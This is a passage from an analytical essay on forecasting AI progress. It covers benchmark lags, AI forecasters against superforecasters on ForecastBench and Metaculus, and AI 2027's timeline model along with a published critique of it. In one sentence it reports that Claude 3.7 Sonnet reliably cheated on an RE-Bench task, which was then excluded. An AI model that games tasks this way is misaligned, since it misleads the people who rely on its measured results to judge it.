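| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Computing power used in training | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Estimating a model's general ability from its release date, then using that estimate to predict the skill, cut the error by a quarter to a third compared with predicting the skill directly from the date. When forecasts started from computing power instead, using Elo as the measure of general ability made them much less accurate. Each test had few leading models to predict, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

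For the real forecasts, they used release date and Elo because many of the newest models lacked the scores needed to calculate the principal component. They predicted that by January 2026 AI agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. (The paper's introduction has 55% and 85%.) They gave no uncertainty interval for these headline forecasts.

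Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the highest scores at the time. The model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that provides little more than a command line.

| Scaffold | Forecast for January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | 74% | 20 too low |
| Strong | 87% | 81% | 6 too high |

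The forecast for strong scaffolds was good, with an error smaller than the method's typical 9.5 points. It may have been too high because the fitted curve assumed that agents could eventually solve every task, even though some of the benchmark's tests were faulty.

The forecast for simple scaffolds missed by about twice the typical error. Mini-SWE-agent isn't the scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used, so the exact size of the miss is uncertain, but its direction is almost certain. They had warned that their method didn't account for the new practice of letting models reason for longer and might be too conservative.

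Together, the two forecasts also implied a 33-point gap between simple and strong scaffolds, but the actual gap was about 7 points. Working well without an elaborate scaffold was a lagging skill, and it caught up much faster than predicted. By then, developers were training models to use tools and check their own work, which good scaffolds had previously made them do.

Pimpale and colleagues used the same method for Cybench, a set of security exercises, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. The RE-Bench forecast had weaker support because it used scores from only eight models and there were no public results for strong scaffolds.

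### How general the ability is

Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. The choice of benchmarks doesn't seem to affect the index much. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with another one built from different benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

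Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Knowing that a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at both planning and execution does little to help a forecaster predict whether planning will catch up with execution.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025), Epoch AI looked for further dimensions. The first principal component accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and the second is borderline significant. Models that rank high on the second are good at working as agents and using computers, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which is why Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

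Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general ability would predict. Their shortfall in mathematics may have been shrinking, since it was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

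Such differences can be as large as the lags. If a developer's models are 5 points weaker in one field than in general, they will reach a given score there about four months later than the index predicts. The index also gives little information about specialised systems, which Epoch AI notes can get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. It could not have predicted how quickly scaffolds would improve machine-checked proofs.

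Researchers disagree on how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant dimension. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. A lagging skill will improve even if nobody works on it if the ability is deep, but if developers have to work on each skill separately, the lag will last only as long as they keep dividing their effort in the same way. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for separate abilities, and I expect that explanation to be closer to the truth for skills that developers train directly.

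### When the trend breaks

The lag formula also assumes steady growth, but growth sped up abruptly in late 2024 with the first *reasoning models*, which generate reasoning before they answer. In Epoch AI's latest fit, the best earlier models gained 6 points a year and the best reasoning models gained 14. At the slower rate, the 10-point lag would be 20 months instead of 8.6.

General ability also jumped suddenly. At the start of September 2024, the trend for earlier models was at about 132.5, so a skill requiring 142.5 would have seemed 20 months away, in spring 2026. But OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024.

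Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their version of the index and found a smaller error. They fitted a line to data up to September 2024, which they chose as the worst moment to make a forecast, and it only slightly underestimated the next year's progress. In a separate analysis, they put the break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards.

A forecaster could watch for changes in the growth rate and update the estimated lag. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, a doubling of the growth rate became detectable within two to three months under realistic conditions. But the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one.

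The speed-up did not show up in every skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three: the general index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. For the fourth, built from WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML record also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend.

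If WeirdML did keep its old pace, the one-ability model fails, and updating its growth rate can't fix it. Faster growth in a single general ability should speed up every skill and shorten every lag. But some skills sped up and another did not, so the lag between them would have grown. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers.

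There may have been another break in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to data as of 1 September, predicted that a record-setting model in early November would score about 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. This forecast was for general ability, not for a lag. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). One model is not enough to establish a new growth rate, and scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index.

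METR also found signs of faster growth in its assessment of Anthropic that month. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times was also plausible. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. If growth on the index became 1.4 to 2 times as fast, a 10-point lag would shrink from 8.6 months to about 4 to 6 months.

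## AI forecasters and superforecasters on two kinds of question

Superforecasters used to be clearly better than AI models at putting probabilities on future events, such as whether a ceasefire will hold. Here people have the leading skill and AI has the lagging one, but the arithmetic of catching up is the same as for two AI skills. Unlike most of the other cases, this one has published catch-up dates that have already passed. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave dates, with 95% intervals, for when AI would match superforecasters on two kinds of question.

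### How ForecastBench keeps score

The institute runs ForecastBench, a test that gives AI models 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices, inflation figures and counts of riots. One from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are *market questions*, which come from websites that combine many people's bets or forecasts into one probability, called the market price. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

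The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench averages the scores for each type of question and gives the two types equal weight.

The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer models answer different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. It uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty of a market question, and estimates the difficulty of a dataset question with a statistical model, from the scores of everyone who answered.

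The institute measured the superforecasters only once, so the models reach parity when they catch up to that fixed level. The crossing formula therefore reduces to the gap divided by the models' yearly gain.

### Three sets of dates

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger made the October 2025 forecasts by fitting straight lines to the best models' scores. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds revised those forecasts in January 2026.

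| Questions | October 2025 forecast | 95% interval | January 2026 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | June 2026 | Parity in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | August 2026 | An AI system ranked higher by late June 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | November 2026 | A statistical tie by July 2026 |

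In October 2025, the superforecasters' overall score was 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year, so the gap of 0.020 would take 1.25 years to close. That gives January 2027 if counted from October 2025, or May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. The published date, November 2026, lies between the two because it depends on the fitted line rather than on one model. A line with that slope that reaches 0.081 in November 2026 would have been at about 0.098 in October 2025, 13 months earlier.

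The same calculation in reverse gives the remaining gap for each type of question. The trend on dataset questions was improving by 0.020 a year and had about 0.013 to go, while the trend on market questions was improving by 0.015 a year and had about 0.006 to go. The projected catch-up date for market questions was earlier but much less certain. Its interval began seven months before the forecast was published, so the data did not rule out that models had already caught up on those questions.

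The overall date was later than the dates for dataset and market questions, even though a model that matches the superforecasters on both types must match them overall. This happened because different models held the two records. OpenAI's o3 was the best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, and no single model's average was as good as the average of the two records.

The institute changed its overall forecast again in March 2026, this time to a later date. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, put parity in March 2027, with an interval from February 2026 to January 2028. They also introduced the *Brier Index*, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so that perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. A linear trend on this scale gave a parity date of May 2027. They had no strong evidence that progress was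 more linear on one scale than on the other.

### The tie in July

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that in May AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions. On market questions, a system from the startup Cassi now ranked above them. Overall, Cassi's system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

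Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that a forecaster exactly as good as the superforecasters would do at least this much worse by chance 41% of the time. The other entries had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which are weaker evidence of equality because a test with limited data can easily miss a real difference.

The October forecasts were therefore about a month too late for dataset questions and about three months too early for market questions. The market date could be either 10 May, the date on Cassi's entry, or 29 June, when the entry first appeared above the superforecasters, because ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new system. Both fall between the dates forecast in October and January.

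*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives overall Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI in the autumn, a difference of about 0.0006 in Brier score. The October 2025 trend line implied a gap of about 0.001 a year later, while a persistence forecast would have left it at 0.020, so the trend was far more accurate here. The institute's last forecast before the tie was May 2027, ten months after the July announcement, which made it less accurate than its first.

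### Forecasts by people

The statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed on Cowen's podcast about when AI would match superforecasters. In July 2024 Silver expected it to take at least 10 to 15 years, and Cowen expected two to three. A year later, according to a transcript in New Savanna (2025), Silver thought his estimate was still "probably about right". Cowen now said one to two years, which again meant between July 2026 and July 2027. The July 2026 tie came at the start of that range. Neither gave a probability or named a test. In October 2025 Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the word "superforecaster", told Cowen that the institute's best guess was "probably sometime in 2026", according to Marginal Revolution's *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025).

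The institute also surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In results from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench bar by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. These dates look late, though tying the bar does not count as beating it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that people underestimated AI progress more broadly, superforecasters and the public most of all.

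Many panel members doubted that beating the bar would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists their reasons, including the age of the human scores, the many data-heavy questions and the many AI entries. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objections are worth checking.

### A human score from 2024

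The superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024, on many questions at once and under time pressure. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives an average of about eight forecasters per question, compared with at least 16 in its own basic service, where they also work in teams and update their forecasts. The July 2024 forecasts were probably worse than the best that superforecasters can do. A reader of the forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with a crowd's median is unfair to the model because the median usually beats the crowd's individual members.

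The bar is also imprecise. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed the public data and found that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On those, they beat the market price by 0.0173 in Brier score, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The width of that interval equals more than two years of AI progress at 0.015 a year. The institute's published intervals were too narrow because they covered only the uncertainty in fitting the models' line.

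The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. It fell because the average difficulty of all market questions had risen by 37%, which lowered the index for everyone. ForecastBench calculates the index by subtracting a forecaster's margin over the market from the average difficulty, taking the square root, subtracting that from 1 and multiplying by 100. The average difficulty in August was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' margin of 0.0173 gave an index of 75.6 and Cassi's margin of 0.0220 gave 76.6. The ranking on a given date is still meaningful, but comparing Cassi's August index with the superforecasters' April one would wrongly put the humans ahead.

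The projected line gave nearly the right date for AI to catch up, but progress came in a jump that the line did not predict. In April, the best AI system's Brier score on market questions was 0.059, against 0.039 for the superforecasters. At an improvement of 0.015 a year, closing that gap would have taken until about August 2027. Cassi's May entry closed it within weeks.

### Copying the market price

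Most models on the main leaderboard are given a recent market price along with each market question, and some just repeat it. Bastani and colleagues had noticed this in October. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. The market forecast in the table therefore partly reflected a trend in how well models copied prices. Models that were not given the prices were improving more than twice as fast, by 0.036 a year, but from a much lower level.

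Dominus calculates that submitting the price shown in the question would have scored 70.9 on the index in August. The institute's own models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%. Copying the price can bring a model close to the superforecasters' 75.6 but not up to it, so a trend made up of models that copy should have levelled off below that score.

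Cassi scored well above this level. The price shown is about ten days old when forecasts are due, but even copying the latest price would earn only 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen the older prices. Copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's result, though its system does use the price. When the system's forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. In an earlier version, this step improved the score by nearly 0.01, or about eight months of progress at the market trend's rate.

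Few other systems have shown such skill. Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None, including the superforecasters', was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. When each was tested alone, Cassi had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters had 0.017. Dominus justifies testing these two separately by saying that others had singled them out earlier. But the institute had singled out Cassi for its high ranking on much the same data, so the separate test is less independent than this justification suggests.

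In June, shortly before Cassi's result appeared, Vaticinus Research (2026) reached a similar conclusion about ordinary models in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. It found that these models added almost no information beyond the market price and that newer ones did no better, while superforecasters added much more.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

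### Scaffolds and lucky entries

The October forecasts were based on models that received a simple prompt and had no access to news. Bastani and colleagues warned that these models' scores probably understated what AI could do, and opened the leaderboard to outside systems at the same time. The systems that reached parity in July were outside systems. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning. In January, xAI described a simpler approach that averages eight forecasts from one model with search tools.

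Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate by the forecasting site Metaculus that such scaffolds help as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In November, Alexander (2026) put the difference at about six months in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and expected plain models to match top humans by the end of the year. If so, the October forecasts, which were based on plain models, were about six months early for those models on dataset questions and about nine months early on market questions. Both results would still fall within the forecast intervals. The forecasts looked nearly exact because they projected a trend in plain models but were compared with results from models with scaffolds.

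Having many entries also makes an early win more likely. Suppose ten systems are slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 10% chance of ranking above them by luck. If their results were independent, the chance of at least one ranking above them would be 65%. Luck of this kind may explain why four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, after more questions had been resolved, only one still did.

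By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. Luck is a less convincing explanation for so many, even though they answered overlapping questions and some came from the same company. Only Cassi and one anonymous entry were ahead on market questions, so the evidence there is much weaker.

The institute had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses. In its July post, it warned that the comparison with 2024 "grows less reliable over time" and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. Dominus asked why it measures difficulty by the price on the day forecasts are due rather than the older price shown. The institute replied that systems on the main leaderboard can use tools to look up the latest price.

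### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Each season, Metaculus has AI systems, or *bots*, answer the same new questions as ten professional forecasters, so it doesn't rely on the old human baseline. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which the superforecasters of 2024 could not do. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, so they can't copy them. Unlike ForecastBench, Metaculus includes some questions that ask for a number or a choice among several options.

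For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it, and a score of 0 means that both gave it the same probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series.

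| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A straight line through the first four scores moves away from parity by about 3.5 points a quarter. In October 2025, a forecaster using only this series would have predicted that parity would never come, while ForecastBench's trend put it in November 2026. AI forecasters then nearly reached parity within two seasons. The early scores were noisy, with intervals of about ten points on either side in most seasons, so the apparent decline was never well established.

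The professionals still won in summer 2026, but their lead was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). They also took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true of most earlier seasons, but not of spring or summer.

These results, obtained against live opponents and with a different scoring rule, support ForecastBench's finding that the best specialised systems tie with top human forecasters. They don't support a claim that AI is ahead. Not every bot does this well, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

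In its own July forecast for Metaculus, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best scaffolded systems were at about 31 points on the site's scale, compared with 36 for the professionals, and that bots were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the 5-point gap would close in about six months, in January 2027. The forecast gave no interval, and the summer results suggest that parity may come slightly earlier.

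Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, are harder to interpret. Two humans beat every bot in spring 2026, but on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville (2026) reports these results in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier he thought AI was far behind, but he says he no longer does. He works with a company that enters bots, but he compares the contests to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof of equality.

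### After the tie

Neither set of results shows whether AI will now pull ahead. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because they argue that people are already close to the limit set by chance. Astral Codex Ten instead extends the Metaculus trend and predicts that bots will be well ahead by mid-2027. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a straight-line extrapolation should fail soon after parity, even if it predicted parity well.

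The answer may also differ for other kinds of forecast. *Conditional questions* ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. About a year ago, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Alexander reports that experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, and that a new benchmark was in preparation.

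The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford reported in October that the institute was still gathering forecasts, and it appears to have published no results by early December. Good Judgment fears that the round will repeat the old design, and wants a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers. If superforecasters do better in the new round than in 2024, AI may turn out not to have matched them in 2026 after all.

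## AI 2027 and the sum of remaining gaps in coding skill

ForecastBench's catch-up dates came from a line fitted to scores on one test. No test covers everything that a software engineer at a leading AI company does, so Lifland and Jurkovic tried a different method, which they called "benchmarks and gaps", in *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025). They predicted when AI would master a benchmark, listed the skills it would still lack, estimated how many months each would take and added up the months. Their forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the research group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

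AI 2027 forecasts the arrival of the *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The forecast is therefore about when AI reaches a set threshold rather than parity.

### RE-Bench as the starting point

The benchmark was RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. Its tasks resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as making a program run faster or writing a script to train a model. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

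The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic put saturation at 1.5, which they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. They used the word more loosely than usual, since they assumed scores could eventually rise to about 2.0.

An S-curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then adjusted that date by judgement. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and the forecasting company FutureSearch both gave an 80% interval of September 2025 to January 2031.

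### Seven gaps

Each gap ends at a milestone that includes all the earlier ones, so adding the months doesn't count any progress twice. The table gives each forecaster's median, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete software projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and tests, 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
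| Engineering complexity | Work across files totalling 500,000 lines instead of 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback | Manage without supplied tests, from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times as fast, with 30 copies per engineer | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
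| Unknown others | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's sum is more than twice Jurkovic's, even though FutureSearch had the lowest estimate for the time horizon gap. The sums differ by 42 months, and 27 of those come from the estimates for working without feedback and for other, unknown gaps.

### Which estimates rested on data

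The time-horizon gap had the firmest basis, because METR had measured how fast time horizons were growing. Lifland's central estimates were a time horizon of under three hours for an AI that has just saturated RE-Bench and about 90 hours for the milestone. At three months each, the five doublings between them would take 15 months, close to the 18-month median of his simulations. But the forecasters had measurements only for the current doubling time, and had to guess the starting level, the target and how much faster doublings would be by then.

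On cost and speed, Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. At the median rate, a 30-fold reduction takes about ten and a half months. But most of those figures came from question-and-answer tests, while the milestone concerns month-long projects.

The estimate for engineering complexity used a rough count of lines of code in METR's tasks. Lifland guessed that the larger codebases were equivalent to two more doublings of task size, which would take six months. He then halved that time because no other part of the task would get harder at the same time.

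Jurkovic measured a lag for working without feedback by comparing METR's messier and less messy tasks. Among tasks under an hour, the best model in February 2025 succeeded on about 60% of the messier ones, a rate that models had passed on the less messy ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. Yet Jurkovic's median estimate for the gap was only three months, partly because an AI that could manage month-long projects would already have learned much of the skill. This adjustment is reasonable, but it had more effect on the estimate than the measurement did.

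Lifland estimated six months for the same gap by multiplying three guessed ranges, using OpenAI's o3-mini for the arithmetic. FutureSearch was more pessimistic because AI agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that depends so heavily on a scoring program may do much worse without one.

The last three judgements, on parallel projects, specialisation and unknown other gaps, had almost no data behind them. Lifland based his judgement on specialisation on his sense that it was a little harder than parallel projects.

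### Why the medians do not add up

Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. Each has a median of 3 months, so the medians add to 6. But if the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months, and their median is 10. The median total is higher than 6 because a slow gap adds six months relative to its median, while a fast gap saves only two.

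The forecasters' ranges were lopsided in the same way. Lifland's 80% interval for engineering complexity ran from half a month to 18 months, which gives a median of 3 months and a mean of about 8 under the lognormal distribution he used.

Correlation between the gaps lowers the median total again. If both gaps in the example are always fast, middling or slow together, the total is 2, 6 or 18 months, and its median is 6, the same as the sum of the medians. But extreme totals become more likely, and the chance of an 18-month total rises from one in nine to one in three. Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7 because they thought that if one of these abilities proves hard, the others probably will too. With that correlation and Lifland's ranges, the median total is roughly 50 months instead of 42.5.

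AI speed-ups have a larger, opposite effect. The gaps are measured in months at the 2024 pace, but in the model, AI increasingly helps with its own development. In Lifland's median case, a superhuman coder makes progress in algorithms 8.5 times as fast. Half of all progress in the model comes from algorithms and half from computing power, which does not speed up, so overall progress becomes 4.75 times as fast. The pace rises gradually towards that level as the gaps close, so the last gaps take a fraction of their listed time.

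Lifland's median for the saturation of RE-Bench was around the start of 2027. Adding 42.5 months gives the second half of 2030, but his median for the superhuman coder was December 2028. Without the speed-ups from AI's help, it would have been about four years later. Jurkovic's median for the superhuman coder was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. The 80% intervals were very wide, and Lifland's ran from December 2025 to after 2050. A forecaster who overestimates AI's help shortens every gap at once, and estimating the individual gaps more carefully will not correct the error.

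### An outside critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined the forecast and its code at length and argued that the RE-Bench step was useless. An S-curve fitted freely to the scores levelled off near their current values, so the forecasters had supplied the ceiling themselves. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. The simulation did not use the curve's date anyway, but drew on ranges that each forecaster had chosen. And since METR's time-horizon data already described current models, the forecasters had no reason to start from a guessed time horizon at a guessed future date.

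The AI Futures Project replied in full in December 2025. *AI 2027*'s forecasters had good reason to impose a ceiling, since the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0 and a curve that flattens at about 0.5 must be wrong. They had also published their adjusted ranges, but agreed they should have explained them better. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* answers the criticism that the RE-Bench step was pointless with "We basically agree". It attributes the problem to time pressure and says the next model omits the step.

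titotal had less to say about the gaps themselves, but objected that nobody can validate guesses about a technology that does not exist yet. There was also an inconsistency in the engineering estimate. It assumed that time horizons would still be doubling every three months, although in the model's faster-growing version the doublings should have become much shorter by then. The reply accepts that this might be true.

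The most consequential mistake was in how much the model had AI speed up algorithmic research. titotal ran the model backwards and found that it put the pace of research in 2022 at about 0.6 times what it would have been without AI, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. This exposed a bug that made algorithmic progress about 3.1 times as fast halfway to the superhuman coder, when Lifland had intended 1.9. Fixing it pushed back by nine months the median of a simpler companion model, which only extended METR's time-horizon trend. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few of the team's own, moved that model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

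Lifland had already revised the benchmarks-and-gaps model in May 2025, moving its median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, which added eight months, took into account that discoveries become harder to make as research goes on.

titotal also thinks people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theory or a good fit to past data. The forecasters reply that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly agrees with them, objecting that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with the past. I think the forecasters are right that a model is worth having, but its medians should have carried less weight, because a single coding error made a difference of nine months, more than any of Lifland's gaps except time horizon.

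### Has any gap closed?

No published result appears to show when an AI system first scored 1.5 on RE-Bench under the forecast's rules, which also require the system to cost no more than a human. So it is unclear when to start counting the time needed to close the remaining gaps, or whether the S-curve's date of 2026 was right.

The milestones are even harder to check. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that no benchmark could yet test them, and still no benchmark covers the full list. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, well short of the 90-hour target. If the 80% time horizon had doubled every four months from its 15 minutes in early 2025, it would be nine or ten hours in December 2026. Reaching 90 hours would then take three more doublings, or about another year.

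None of the seven gaps can be counted as closed. Maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, which is indirect evidence that working without feedback was still a problem in 2025. On METR's tasks in early 2025, AI was already typically about 30 times cheaper than people and, on average, about five times as fast. But those tasks were short, and the milestone requires the same advantage on projects that models could not yet complete.

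The forecasters have instead graded the *AI 2027* scenario, which made predictions for particular dates. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress to the end of 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, giving each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally raises the figure to a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power.

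The individual results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team had published, which contained an error.
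- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- *Uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up research, was well behind.

Uplift got a low grade mainly because the team lowered its estimate of the starting point. In April 2025 the team believed AI was already speeding up research noticeably. METR's trial with experienced developers, published later, found that AI slowed them down. The team then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year ended up at about the level it had originally assumed for the beginning. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade too harsh, since uplift had improved during the year.

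In August 2026 the team raised its assessment to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. It calculated that coding would be fully automated in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace. Both assessments measure how closely events have followed a scenario about the whole field, so they can't show whether the seven gaps were the right ones or whether feedback would take 3 months or 18.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

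The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both of the team's April models on December 31, 2025. It extends METR's time-horizon trend instead of using a list of gaps. The extension ends at the level that the forecaster thinks would be enough for an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The table shows the overall medians of Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, after they adjusted for factors outside the models.

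| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |

The new model's own dates were three to five years later than the old ones, mostly because the team had changed its assumptions and less because of new evidence about AI progress. Of the five-year difference from the old time-horizon model, about two years came from a smaller effect from AI speed-ups. About one year each came from slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates of time-horizon growth.

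Lifland's overall median had moved by only about two years because he had distrusted the April model and put his own forecast later than its result. This adjustment was a good guess about unknown errors.

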